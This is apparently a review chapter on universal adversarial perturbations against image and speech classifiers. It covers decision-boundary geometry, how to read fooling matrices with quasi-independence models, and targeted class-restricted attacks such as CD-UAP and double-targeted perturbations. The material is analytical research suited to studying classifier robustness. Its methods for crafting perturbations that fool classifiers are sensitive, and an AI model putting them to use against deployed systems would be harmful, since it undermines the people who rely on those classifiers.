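A single pattern can cross the boundaries near many different images only if those boundaries have something in common. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for this common structure in CaffeNet. They took a set of validation images and computed the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label. This perturbation meets the nearest boundary at right angles, so its direction is the boundary's normal. They scaled the normals to the same length and made them the columns of a matrix.

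A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions that describe such a set of columns, in order of importance. Each direction has a singular value, which is large if many columns have a large component along that direction. In a linear classifier with two labels, all normals lie along one line, so only one singular value is above zero. If the normals point in random directions, the values decrease slowly. CaffeNet's values fell quickly, so a few directions account for most of the normals.

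To check that these directions matter, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 and scaled it to an l2 norm of 2,000. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same norm. The noise's projection onto the space spanned by those 100 directions has a norm of only about 50.

A rapid decay is evidence that images share vulnerable directions, but it does not show that a network is unusual, because images also share them in linear classifiers. In a linear classifier, every normal is the difference between the weights of two labels, so with 1,000 labels the normals span at most 999 dimensions.

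The same work estimates that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet image. This estimate is the distance to the nearest decision boundary multiplied by the square root of the number of dimensions, so that distance is about 50. A universal perturbation with a norm of 2,000 is therefore about 40 times as long as the shortest perturbation that would change a typical image's label.

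### The flat model

A year later, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proved two theorems about when universal perturbations must exist. Both assume that every image is the same distance from its nearest boundary, and both use that distance as the unit of length.

The flat model treats the boundary near each image as a flat surface. Suppose that the normals lie almost entirely within m dimensions, so that each keeps at least a share 1 − ξ of its length when projected onto them. The theorem then guarantees a vector v with a norm of at most

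√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

where e is about 2.718, such that either v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. In the proof, v is a random vector from the m dimensions. Averaged over all possible draws, the share of images that v or −v fools is at least 1 − δ, so at least one draw must reach that share.

Allowing either v or −v makes this weaker than the usual definition of a universal perturbation. With two labels and a flat boundary, v moves images with one label across the boundary and images with the other label further from it, while −v does the reverse. Each fills only one of the two off-diagonal cells of the fooling matrix, so if the labels are equally common, neither can fool more than half of the images. Under the flat model, a universal direction therefore exists, but moving one way along it may not be enough.

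The theorem's upper limit on the length of the guaranteed vector is also high. With m = 100 dimensions, δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the limit is 82 times the distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that deep networks usually need more dimensions than they have labels. With 1,000 dimensions, the limit rises to about 260 times the distance, compared with about 40 times for the perturbations they found in 2016. Those results are consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't explain why perturbations so far below the limit succeed.

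### The curved model

Moving an image parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it. If the boundary bends towards the image, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call positive curvature, a sideways move in either direction eventually crosses it. If the boundaries near most images bend this way along the same directions, one vector v can take most images across, and so can −v.

The second theorem makes this precise. It assumes m dimensions in which the boundary near almost every image has a curvature of at least κ, except along a small share β of directions. It then guarantees a vector v with a norm of at most

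√(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images. More curvature allows a shorter vector. With m = 100, δ = 0.2 and an invented curvature of 0.01, the limit is about 31 times the distance to the boundary. This theorem proves that a universal perturbation exists in the usual sense.

To test whether real networks meet the condition, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They used only 100 training images to find the directions with the highest average curvature. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of the validation images, at one fifth of the norm at which random noise fools most images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar rate. Random vectors from the space spanned by boundary normals, which should work best under the flat model, had lower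 fooling rates.

They also drew cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundaries. The boundaries were almost flat along random directions but bent strongly towards the images along a universal perturbation, although the algorithm that made the perturbation uses no information about curvature.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) likewise reports that most of the squared length of universal perturbations lies in directions along which the decision boundary is highly curved near many images. It adds that a curved boundary is not necessarily easier to cross than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on how far the boundary is from the image. Curvature helps an attacker when it brings the boundary closer to many images along the same direction.

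Both theorems predict only whether an image changes label, so they bound the diagonal of a fooling matrix but do not predict how the fooled images are distributed over the other cells.

### How flat are real boundaries?

Gupta and colleagues based their formula for class-wise perturbations on a linear approximation, so they tested how flat their MNIST network's decision boundaries are. They perturbed an image of one digit until the network labeled it as another, then searched the line between the original and perturbed images for the point where the two digits' logits are equal. For each pair of digits, they collected many such points and fitted a hyperplane to them, which is the high-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface. R² measures the quality of the fit and is 1 if the hyperplane matches the points perfectly.

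R² was at least 0.9 for 38 of 81 boundaries. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the boundaries are largely linear, which is generous given that more than half fell below 0.9. They also don't explain why there are 81 boundaries, when ten digits form 45 pairs, or 90 if order matters. The result makes it plausible that a linear approximation works well on MNIST, but it provides little evidence about larger networks.

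After adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist perturbed images by training on them, none of the 81 boundaries reached an R² of 0.9, and most had an R² close to zero. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the boundaries are no longer linear. However, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. They measured curvature at individual boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 images for two versions of a ResNet-50, and got broadly similar results on MNIST.

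The two findings can both be true. A boundary may be nearly flat close to each image but oriented differently from one image to the next, so that no single hyperplane fits all the points. Another result from Gupta and colleagues supports this explanation. They applied a singular value decomposition to perturbations computed for individual MNIST images. On the ordinary network, random vectors in the span of the first five singular directions fooled 36% of images on average. After adversarial training, the singular values fell more slowly and such vectors fooled only 1.7% of images. Losing shared directions would protect a network from universal perturbations whether or not its boundaries are curved.

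Results from Paiton and colleagues also complicate the curved model. On the ordinary ResNet-50, boundaries near the images tended to have negative mean curvature, so on average they bent away from the images. This is compatible with the 2017 account, which requires positive curvature only along a few shared directions, because every boundary point they measured curved positively in some directions and negatively in others. But the average also tended to be negative when taken over only the directions that lead to each image's closest boundaries. This suggests that positive curvature is not typical of the boundaries around an image, though it doesn't test shared directions, because they chose the directions separately for each image.

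They also dispute how earlier work calculated curvature. On a sphere, every curvature is one divided by the radius, but a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was far from this value in most of their tests. A related formula, which first scales the gradient to length 1, always had an average error equal to the correct curvature divided by the number of dimensions. One extra zero in the list of curvatures would produce exactly this error, so this formula may be correct for the remaining directions. The exact curvatures in older papers may be unreliable, but the 85% fooling rate on LeNet does not depend on them, because it directly measures how well the directions fool the network.

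### Directions that lead to particular labels

The shared directions help more in reading a fooling matrix if they can be linked to labels. Vadillo and colleagues tested this link on their speech classifier. They used DeepFool to make a perturbation for each of many clips, converted the perturbations into the frequency-based features that the network receives, and applied a singular value decomposition.

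Random vectors with a norm of 100, drawn from the space of the first 100 directions or fewer, fooled about 48% of the clips. The rate was 17% when the directions were computed from random noise instead. Vectors from the space of the first 500 directions fooled only 18%, so the vulnerability is concentrated in relatively few directions.

They then used each direction as a perturbation on its own. Of the first 50 directions, 84% sent more than half of the clips they fooled to "left" or "unknown", the two labels that most often dominated under universal perturbations, and 62% sent more than 80% there. Directions computed from random noise served as a control, and only 32% of them sent more than half of their fooled clips to these two labels.

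DeepFool moves inputs toward the nearest boundary, so these results suggest that "left" and "unknown" are among the closest labels for many clips. If so, the dominant label will often also be the runner-up, and even a weak perturbation will produce a visible dominant column. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations exploit patterns shared by the boundaries around different clips.

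Jetley and colleagues found a similar link in image classifiers. For each label, they took images with other labels, moved them to the boundary with the chosen label and averaged the curvature there. Perturbations along directions in which the boundary bent towards the images changed other labels to the chosen one, and perturbations along directions in which it bent away changed the chosen label to others. Perturbations along flat directions hardly changed the logits over a wide range of sizes. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, adding one faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes made the network label a deer, and most other images, "frog". A pattern for another direction made it give frogs other labels.

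For most images, the curve of the "frog" logit against the size of the pattern had almost the same shape. The curves differed mainly in height, because some images started with a higher "frog" logit. A pattern of a given size therefore shifted the logit by about the same amount in most images, even though the network is not linear.

The curves also show where the linear model fails. They were roughly symmetrical, so subtracting the stripes raised the "frog" logit much as adding them did. In a linear classifier, subtracting a pattern would shift the logit in the opposite direction from adding it. The symmetry is consistent with the curved model, in which adding either v or −v can move an image across the same boundary.

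Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along the most curved directions. In many cases, relatively few of these directions per label preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the same number of flat directions preserved far less. The network therefore also uses the curved directions to recognise ordinary images. A dominant column may reflect the label whose evidence a perturbation imitates, rather than a flaw unrelated to normal classification. However, they selected each direction for its effect on one label, and an untargeted perturbation may combine several directions.

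### What label changes leave open

#### Distance

If a perturbation with an l2 norm of 2,000 changes an image's label, some boundary must lie within 2,000 units of the image. This is a very loose upper limit on the distance to the nearest boundary, which is typically about 50 units. An image that keeps its label gives no lower limit on that distance, because it may be close to a boundary in another direction.

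Paiton and colleagues show that there can be many such directions. They searched for the closest boundary to each image, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of 0.25 along the closest direction reduced the accuracy of their ordinary ResNet-50 from 95% to 2%. The same step along the tenth direction still reduced it to 10%. An image on the diagonal of a fooling matrix could therefore be easy to fool with a different pattern.

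The value in a cell does not measure distance to the decision boundary either. In the logit-shift model, a change from i to j depends on both how far i leads j and how much j gains on i. The classifier may relabel many cats as dogs because the two logits were close to begin with, or because the perturbation favours "dog" strongly enough to overcome even a large lead. Distinguishing these explanations requires the stored logits, because the matrix records only labels.

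#### Curvature

You can't tell from a single matrix whether the perturbation meets a flat boundary head-on or reaches a curved one sideways, because both produce the same label change. A second matrix, for −v, can rule out the simplest flat model, a linear classifier. In that model, reversing the perturbation reverses every shift in the logits, so if v changes some images from i to j, −v can't change any image from i to j. Many images in the same off-diagonal cell of both matrices would therefore be evidence against a linear classifier, and the symmetrical curves that Jetley and colleagues found suggest that this will happen. This result wouldn't show how strongly the boundary bends, or even that it bends smoothly. Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that makes their logits piecewise linear, so what looks like a curve is a series of flat pieces joined at angles.

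#### The path between labels

Image B from the worked example has label 1 until the perturbation reaches 0.75 of its full strength. It then has label 3 up to a strength of 1.25 and label 2 beyond that. A matrix made at double strength records only a change from 1 to 2, but image B never crosses the decision boundary between those two labels. Their logits tie at full strength, where label 3 has a higher logit than either.

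Predictions at intermediate perturbation sizes can recover the sequence of labels each image passes through as the perturbation grows. They show the size at which each image leaves its clean label and which label it enters first. With 20 sizes and 50,000 images, this takes a million predictions. A matrix of these first changes describes the boundaries next to the clean images better than a matrix of the final labels. It still covers only one direction from each image, and it can miss a narrow region that lies between two tested sizes.

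## Reading single cells: does the matrix measure class similarity?

In the earlier four-label example, the largest off-diagonal cell is the one from "cat" to "dog". Cats and dogs look alike, but this cell isn't a reliable measure of their similarity, because the classifier also labels many perturbed trucks and ships "dog".

### Removing the dominant column

The simplest correction is to ignore the "dog" column and look at the remaining fooled images. Of the 22 fooled truck images not labeled "dog", 20 (91%) were labeled "ship", which suggests a link between the two vehicles. But 15 of the 20 fooled cat images not labeled "dog" (75%) were also labeled "ship". So "ship" has a general pull too, which the stronger pull of "dog" had hidden. Removing columns one at a time would soon leave nothing to compare, so estimating the pull of every label at once is better.

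### Predicting a cell from its row and column

Statisticians have a standard tool for this, the quasi-independence model. Goodman (2002), in *Contributions to the statistical analysis of contingency tables*, traces it to his work in the 1960s on social mobility tables, which classify men by their own occupation and their father's. Sons with the same occupation as their father are on the diagonal. The model leaves them out and tests whether the other sons' occupations depend on where they started. Applied to a fooling matrix, it predicts the count in every cell off the diagonal as

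mᵢⱼ = aᵢ bⱼ, for i ≠ j,

where aᵢ reflects how readily images with clean label i change label and bⱼ how strongly label j attracts images in general. A short loop finds values that reproduce the total of every row and column:

1. Set every b to 1.
2. Set each aᵢ to the number of fooled images in row i, divided by the sum of the b values of all labels except i.
3. Set each bⱼ to the number of fooled images in column j, divided by the sum of the a values of all labels except j.
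4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

These are the predictions for the four-label example. The last column comes from a second fit that ignores the cell from "dog" to "cat".

| Change | Observed | Predicted | Predicted without dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat to dog | 60 | 56.5 | 53.8 |
| cat to truck | 5 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| cat to ship | 15 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| dog to cat | 10 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
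| dog to truck | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| dog to ship | 4 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| truck to cat | 2 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| truck to dog | 48 | 49.5 | 50.2 |
| truck to ship | 20 | 14.4 | 17.1 |
| ship to cat | 3 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| ship to dog | 42 | 44.1 | 45.9 |
| ship to truck | 10 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

In the first fit, the largest cell is 6% above its prediction, while the count of dogs classified as cats, ten, is almost three times its prediction. The chi-square statistic, which adds up (observed − predicted)² / predicted over all cells, is 27.2 with 5 degrees of freedom. If the model were true, a value this high would occur in fewer than one table in 10,000.

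The model can be fitted to any chosen set of cells, so a researcher can leave out a suspicious cell along with the diagonal. Without the cell from "dog" to "cat", chi-square falls to 5.5 with 4 degrees of freedom, which chance alone would reach in about one table in four. The apparent link from trucks to ships mostly disappears, since the model now predicts 17.1 images and the table has 20. This table gives good evidence for only one label pair, dog to cat, which is one of the smaller cells. That pair was singled out using the same table, so it still needs confirmation on other images.

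The ordinary test of independence would be misleading here. It multiplies the row total by the column total and divides by the number of fooled images, so it predicts that about ten of the 15 fooled dogs will be labeled dog, which is impossible. It then predicts that only one will be labeled cat, so the ten that were labeled cat seem a much larger excess than in the first fit above.

A dominant label also limits how far the cells in its column can exceed their predictions. Only 80 cats changed label, so the cell from "cat" to "dog" could not exceed about 1.5 times its prediction, however similar the animals. On VGG-16, brain coral received 93% of all perturbed images, so no class's share can exceed that average by more than about 7%. Label pairs are therefore easier to detect outside the dominant column, but ImageNet data are sparse there. On VGG-16, about 2,600 images changed to other labels,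 and they are spread over almost a million cells. If they were scattered evenly at random, about three cells would hold two or more images. With the 31,000 such images on AlexNet, about 480 cells would hold two or more, and about five of those would hold three or more. Real columns are uneven, which makes such coincidences more common.

Row effects can also be mistaken for label pairs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) describes a network trained to resist perturbations. It reports that on one set of aerial images, most of the network's errors are images misclassified as "Meadows", and that a disproportionate share of these are images of "Bare soil". The network may confuse bare soil with meadows in particular, or it may only misclassify bare soil more often than other classes. Comparing the count in the bare soil/meadows cell with a quasi-independence prediction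 would distinguish the two.

Friendly (2011), in *Packages for quasi-symmetry and quasi-independence*, recommends the R packages gnm and vcdExtra for anyone who would rather not write the loop.

### Measuring similarity without the perturbation

A cell well above its predicted value identifies a label pair but does not explain why the value is high. To argue that the two classes are similar, a researcher needs a measure of similarity that does not depend on the perturbation.

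The confusion matrix for clean images is an obvious candidate for measuring class similarity, because it records which classes the network already mixes up. It requires true labels, and an accurate network makes few mistakes to count. It can also have dominant columns of its own, so the same model should be fitted to it before it is compared with the fooling matrix.

WordNet gives a measure of class similarity that does not depend on the network, such as the number of steps between two labels in its hierarchy. But this measures similarity of meaning rather than appearance, so a snake and a garden hose are far apart even though photographs of them can look much alike.

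The network's last layer gives another measure. It has a list of weights wᵢ for each label, and labels with similar weights respond to similar features. The cosine between two lists is only meaningful after subtracting the average list w̄:

similarity(i, j) = cos(wᵢ − w̄, wⱼ − w̄).

Adding the same numbers to every label's weights would shift all logits equally and change no prediction, but it would change the uncorrected cosines. Another measure compares the last hidden layer's average response to the clean images of each class. Both measures are useless in a network with complete neural collapse, because every pair of labels has the same cosine, −1/(K − 1).

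*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) uses the responses of a late layer in this way. Untargeted attacks on individual cat images tend to produce the label "dog", and the two classes lie close together in a two-dimensional map of the responses. The paper suggests that such similarities explain why wrong labels are unevenly distributed. The map comes from t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the original responses would be better for measuring similarity.

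Even in attacks on individual images, a large cell shows that many images changed to a label, but the change may still have taken many steps. *Toward Defensive Letter Design* (2023) attacked images of capital letters step by step until a classifier misread them. For each pair of letters, it recorded how many images changed from one to the other and how many steps this took on average. The two tables looked broadly alike, with exceptions. Turning an O into a Q took 17.0 steps on average, while turning a B into an H took only 11.4, although O and Q look more alike.

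### A permutation test for similarity

To test whether label pairs follow similarity, a researcher can correlate the two tables over all off-diagonal cells. For the fooling matrix, the values should be the residuals (observed − predicted) / √predicted, since the raw counts mostly reflect dominance. An ordinary significance test would be too optimistic, because cells in the same row or column are not independent. A permutation test avoids this problem:

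1. Calculate the correlation between the residuals and the similarities.
2. Shuffle the label names in the similarity table, so that each label's row and column move together.
3. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles in which the correlation is at least as high as the original one.

Statisticians call this a Mantel test. The number of labels limits how small its p-value can be, and adding images does not lower that limit. In the four-label example, suppose the similarity table only pairs cats with dogs and trucks with ships. Those two pairs account for 100 label changes, against a prediction of 79.8. The other two ways of pairing the labels fall short of their predictions, with 53 against 65.3 and 67 against 74.8. The grouping by similarity fits best, but with only three possible groupings, it would do so by chance one time in three. CIFAR-10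 has six animals and four vehicles, which allows 210 groupings of the same sizes and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.005.

This test concerns the whole table. To test a single cell, one can simulate many tables in which each fooled image draws a new label other than its clean one, in proportion to the b values, then refit the model to each table and record the largest residual. An observed cell is convincing if its residual exceeds almost all of these maxima. Using the maxima accounts for having searched the whole table to find the cell.

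### When fooling is asymmetric

Similarity is usually symmetric, since a cat resembles a dog as much as a dog resembles a cat. Label changes often are not. Sometimes the asymmetry arises only because one label attracts more images or because the images of one class are easier to fool. The quasi-symmetry model, which Goodman credits to Henri Caussinus, adds a symmetric term to the earlier formula:

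mᵢⱼ = aᵢ bⱼ sᵢⱼ, with sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ.

Quasi-independence is the special case in which s is the same for all pairs. For any three labels, the model implies that multiplying the cells around a loop gives the same result in both directions:

mᵢⱼ mⱼₖ mₖᵢ = mᵢₖ mₖⱼ mⱼᵢ.

In the four-label example, the loop from cat to truck to ship and back to cat gives 5 × 20 × 3 = 300, and the reverse loop gives 15 × 10 × 2 = 300. Because the products are equal, differences in pull and vulnerability can fully explain the asymmetry in all three pairs. For cats, dogs and trucks, the products are 60 × 1 × 2 = 120 and 5 × 48 × 10 = 2,400, so those differences cannot fully explain the asymmetry. But with counts as low as 1 and 2, a few more images could change the ratio a lot.

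#### Triggers for pairs of labels

Real data suggest that much asymmetry has this simple explanation. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) studied triggers, small patterns that make a network give images of one class a chosen wrong label. Attackers can plant triggers during training, but ordinary networks also have natural ones. In one such network, trained on ImageNet, a 25 by 25 pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made the network label 78% of hummingbird images as juncos.

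For an ordinary network with ten labels, they report the size of the trigger needed to change one label to another, for every ordered pair. A smaller trigger means an easier change. The labels are numbered and appear to be those of CIFAR-10 in the usual order. The table compares some of these sizes with predictions from a least-squares fit that adds a row effect and a column effect to the overall average.

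| Change | Trigger size | Predicted size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat to dog | 24 | 38 | −14 |
| dog to cat | 33 | 48 | −15 |
| airplane to ship | 37 | 64 | −27 |
| ship to airplane | 29 | 55 | −26 |
| automobile to truck | 47 | 75 | −28 |
| truck to automobile | 57 | 75 | −18 |
| frog to bird | 32 | 52 | −20 |
| bird to frog | 51 | 56 | −5 |

Turning a cat into a dog takes a smaller trigger than the reverse, but "dog" is also the easiest label to reach from other classes. After the correction, the triggers in both directions are smaller than predicted by almost the same amount, and the same is true of airplanes and ships. Triggers between automobiles and trucks are close to the average size of 58, but the correction shows that they are much smaller than usual for those two classes. The asymmetry between frogs and birds remains, so symmetric similarity does not explain everything.

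#### Sounds that resemble particular words

The speech experiments by Vadillo and colleagues give a similar picture for universal perturbations. They also recorded how often their sounds made to resemble one label fooled clips of each other label. Since most fooled clips received the sound's own label, each rate is roughly a cell of a fooling matrix. The predictions below come from fitting the quasi-independence formula to their table of rates:

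| Clips | Added sound resembles | Fooling rate | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | left | 43% | 20% |
| left | yes | 35% | 17% |
| no | go | 69% | 41% |
| go | no | 72% | 44% |
| up | stop | 58% | 38% |
| stop | up | 26% | 14% |

Relative to the predictions, the link between "up" and "stop" is strong in both directions. Their raw rates look strongly asymmetric because "stop" clips are hard to fool with any of the sounds. "Yes" and "left" have the two highest ratios in the table, though neither raw rate stands out.

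The words in each of these pairs share a sound. "No" and "go" rhyme, "yes" and "left" have the same vowel, and "up" and "stop" end in the same consonant. This is some of the best evidence that universal perturbations can exploit what two classes have in common. But a shared sound is easy to find after the fact. "Left" and "right" are also linked in both directions, at 1.8 and 1.7 times the predictions, and they share little more than a final "t". A proper test would fix a measure of phonetic similarity in advance and compare it with the whole table.

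This table also differs from an ordinary fooling matrix because each label has its own set of perturbations. A single untargeted perturbation may favour one label so strongly that it hides links between the others. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives a reason to expect this, since it reports that triggers for one pair of classes exploit the features that distinguish those two, while universal triggers exploit the features of a single class.

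### Household objects in the GoogLeNet graph

The GoogLeNet graph from 2016 seems at first to support the idea that fooling follows similarity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues printed one of the graph's components, with 16 labels, on a poster for the 2017 presentation of the paper. Most of the labels are household objects: wardrobe, refrigerator, medicine chest, plate rack, quilt, pillow, dining table, microwave, tray and window shade. The others are television, computer keyboard, pencil box, envelope, mosquito net and cash machine.

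All 16 labels name man-made objects, as do 522 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. If 16 labels were chosen at random, all of them would be man-made objects less than once in 30,000 times. However, the component was an illustration and may have been chosen because it looked coherent.

Most arrows in a component lead to the same dominant label, so wardrobes and refrigerators are grouped together mainly because both lead to that label. Even if this example is typical, two labels can share a component without the network changing one into the other. The graph is therefore better evidence of similar rows than of large single cells.

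The perturbation may send these objects to the same label because they share visual features. Many are flat or box-shaped, with straight edges and smooth surfaces, and a perturbation might turn those features into evidence for the same label. This would also explain why a cash machine is grouped with a medicine chest, despite their different meanings. Alternatively, the dominant label may attract any image without much detail, whatever its shape. But a label that attracts images regardless of their content cannot easily explain why man-made objects would cluster. If content made no difference, images of every class would move to the same few labels in the same proportions, and chance would decide which component a class joined.

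Radji's graph for a classifier with 20 labels also had strong links within categories, for instance between "cat" and "dog". But photographs in this dataset often show several objects, and each photograph is counted under only one label. If a picture of someone walking a dog changes from "dog" to "person", the new label is correct, so the change is not evidence that dogs look like people. A change from "chair" to "dining table" may happen only because the two often appear together. Repeating the analysis on photographs of single objects would separate similarity from co-occurrence.

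### Wrong labels in attacks on single images

The strongest evidence that wrong labels tend to be similar to the original ones comes from perturbations made separately for each image. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) noted this tendency and gave examples. The follow-up, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured it on 289,244 perturbed images that fooled at least one network other than the one used to make them. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the network's top five predictions for the clean image.

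The study also used WordNet to check how often the wrong label belonged to the same group as the original. Large groups have an advantage because they contain more of the possible wrong labels, so the table adds the rate expected if all 999 were equally likely:

| Group | Labels | Stayed in the group | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 7 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 |
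| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 14 |
| Furnishings | 25 | 23.5% | 2.4% | 10 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% | 65 |

Canines have the highest raw rate, but arachnids and felines stand out more after this correction. Mechanisms barely exceed chance, probably because the category groups devices that do not look alike. This supports visual similarity rather than similarity in meaning as the explanation.

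Assuming equal chances is still a crude baseline, because some labels may be common wrong answers for images from every group. The published counts allow a better comparison for the broadest categories. When the original label was an organism, 90% of the wrong labels were organisms too. When it was a man-made object, at most 11% were organisms, because 89% were other man-made objects. A general tendency to assign organism labels cannot explain this gap.

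Universal perturbations can behave very differently from attacks on single images. With the perturbation Ye and colleagues made for VGG-16, the network labelled 93% of all images as brain coral, which WordNet classifies as an animal. Even if every exception showed a man-made object, the network must have given that label to at least 87% of the images of man-made objects. Evidence from attacks on single images therefore can't simply be applied to a universal perturbation's fooling matrix.

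Attacks on single images can also produce dominant columns. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) tested networks designed by evolutionary search and found that several of them labelled most misclassified images "cat".

Both patterns can also occur in one network. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) compared a ResNet-50's confusion matrices for clean and altered images. Some alterations made existing confusions more frequent, such as those between dogs and bears or between cars and vans. Others led the network to give images of many classes a single label. One that changed the perspective and left a black background produced many "clock" predictions, perhaps because the result looked like a clock on a wall. Another added textures and produced many "elephant" predictions, which the paper attributes to some of the textures being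 grey like elephant skin.

The balance can also change with the strength of the attack. *Almost for Free* (2026) applied a single small image filter to all images and recorded the wrong labels a ResNet gave. With a filter that changed the images only slightly, 39.1% of the successful attacks produced "window screen", and no other label exceeded 1.6%. With a stronger filter, the most common labels were "swing" at 20.1% and "mountain bike" at 10.4%, and "window screen" was no longer in the top five. The two filters were optimised separately, so this comparison does not show what happens when one perturbation grows. Still, a label pair found at one strength may be missing at another, so a claim that two classes are similar should rest on matrices for several strengths.

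## Testing a suspected label pair with perturbations restricted by class

In the earlier four-label example, the change from "dog" to "cat" stood out once a quasi-independence model had accounted for each label's general tendency to attract images. But an untargeted matrix records the effects of a single perturbation, optimised to fool many images regardless of which labels they change to. A different perturbation might turn dogs into cats far more often, or hardly ever. A more direct test is to optimise a perturbation for the suspected change and compare its success with that of perturbations optimised for other changes.

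Several published methods can test a suspected label pair by restricting the perturbation's source label (the clean label of the images to be fooled), its target label (the label those images should receive) or both.

### Fooling some classes and sparing the rest

CD-UAP, short for class-discriminative universal adversarial perturbation, restricts only the source. Zhang and colleagues designed it because a pattern computed from five CIFAR-100 classes also did great damage to the other 95. CD-UAP gives the two groups opposite goals within one loss, the quantity that the optimisation makes as small as possible:

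L = α L(chosen) + β L(spared).

For an image x with clean label c from a chosen class, the loss is

max( f꜀(x + v) − maxₖ≠꜀ fₖ(x + v), 0 ).

This is the clean label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, and it is set to zero once another label scores higher. For an image from a spared class, the loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the clean label. Half of each training batch comes from the chosen classes. When Zhang and colleagues drew batches at random instead, with equal weights, the 95 spared classes outweighed the five chosen ones, whose accuracy fell by only 8 percentage points.

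With balanced batches, accuracy fell by 48.8 points on the five chosen classes and 17.3 on the rest. The drop on the rest was about a third of what it was when the perturbation wasn't designed to spare them. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues attacked groups of three related classes with an l-infinity limit of 15. A perturbation for aircraft lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 78.7 points on those classes and 16.1 on all others. A perturbation for space objects was barely selective on VGG-16, lowering accuracy by 20.0 points on those classes and 18.5 on all others.

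CD-UAP is useful for testing a pair because it does not set a target label. If a researcher chooses dogs as the only class to fool and the classifier labels most of them as cats, the optimisation produced that result without cats being specified. Dominant labels should also be less of a problem, since a pattern that pulls every image towards one label would also change predictions for the classes the attack is meant to spare. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy but not adversarial labels, so a researcher would have to build the fooling matrix from new predictions.

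### From one source label to one target label

Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019), in *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, restrict both ends. They look for a perturbation v, with a norm of at most η, that gives images of one source class the target label t with at least a chosen probability ζ:

P( k(x + v) = t ) ≥ ζ, for x from the source class.

The algorithm lowers the cross-entropy between the classifier's predictions for perturbed source images and the target label. At the same time, it lowers the cross-entropy between the classifier's predictions for other perturbed images and those images' own labels. A scaling factor keeps either group's gradients from dominating.

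Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, work with logits instead. For a source image with clean label c, their loss is

max( f꜀ − maxₖ≠꜀ fₖ, 0 ) + max( maxₖ≠ₜ fₖ − fₜ, −D ),

with all logits measured on the perturbed image. The first term is the one from CD-UAP. The second rewards the target label for leading all others, up to a margin of D. To this they add α times the cross-entropy of the spared images. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes the added term as preserving the true labels, whereas the original formula preserves the classifier's own clean predictions. In practice the two are the same, because Benz and colleagues train only on correctly classified images.

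Both groups measure side effects by leakage, the share of images from other classes that receive the target label. In the fooling matrix of a perturbation made to turn i into j, success is the cell Fᵢⱼ and leakage is the weighted average of the other off-diagonal cells in column j. Leakage does not count images from other classes that change to a label other than j.

These are the main results. All the l-infinity limits are 15, and the ranges cover averages for four networks:

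| Study | Images | Success | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and colleagues | ImageNet, l-infinity limit | 71–86% | 24–37% |
| Akhtar and colleagues | ImageNet, l2 limit of 4,500 | 71–90% | 30–56% |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Faces, l-infinity limit | 82% | 1.9% |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet | about 75% | about 16% |
| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | about 80% | about 22% |
| Benz and colleagues | Satellite images and household objects | over 94% | about 30% |

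Leakage was lowest for faces and traffic signs. On VGG-16, one perturbation changed the predicted label of every "end of previous limitation" sign to "end of no passing" and leaked onto only 1.1% of other signs. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that leakage is low for faces because a face fills most of the picture, leaving little irrelevant background. Benz and colleagues point out that signs of the same kind vary little. In both cases, the optimisation can use details that nearly all the source images share and other images lack.

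The term that spares other classes is essential for keeping leakage low. When Benz and colleagues removed it, success rose to almost 100%, but leakage averaged 74.5% on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10. If a perturbation turns nearly every image into a cat, its success on dog images is not evidence of a weakness specific to dogs.

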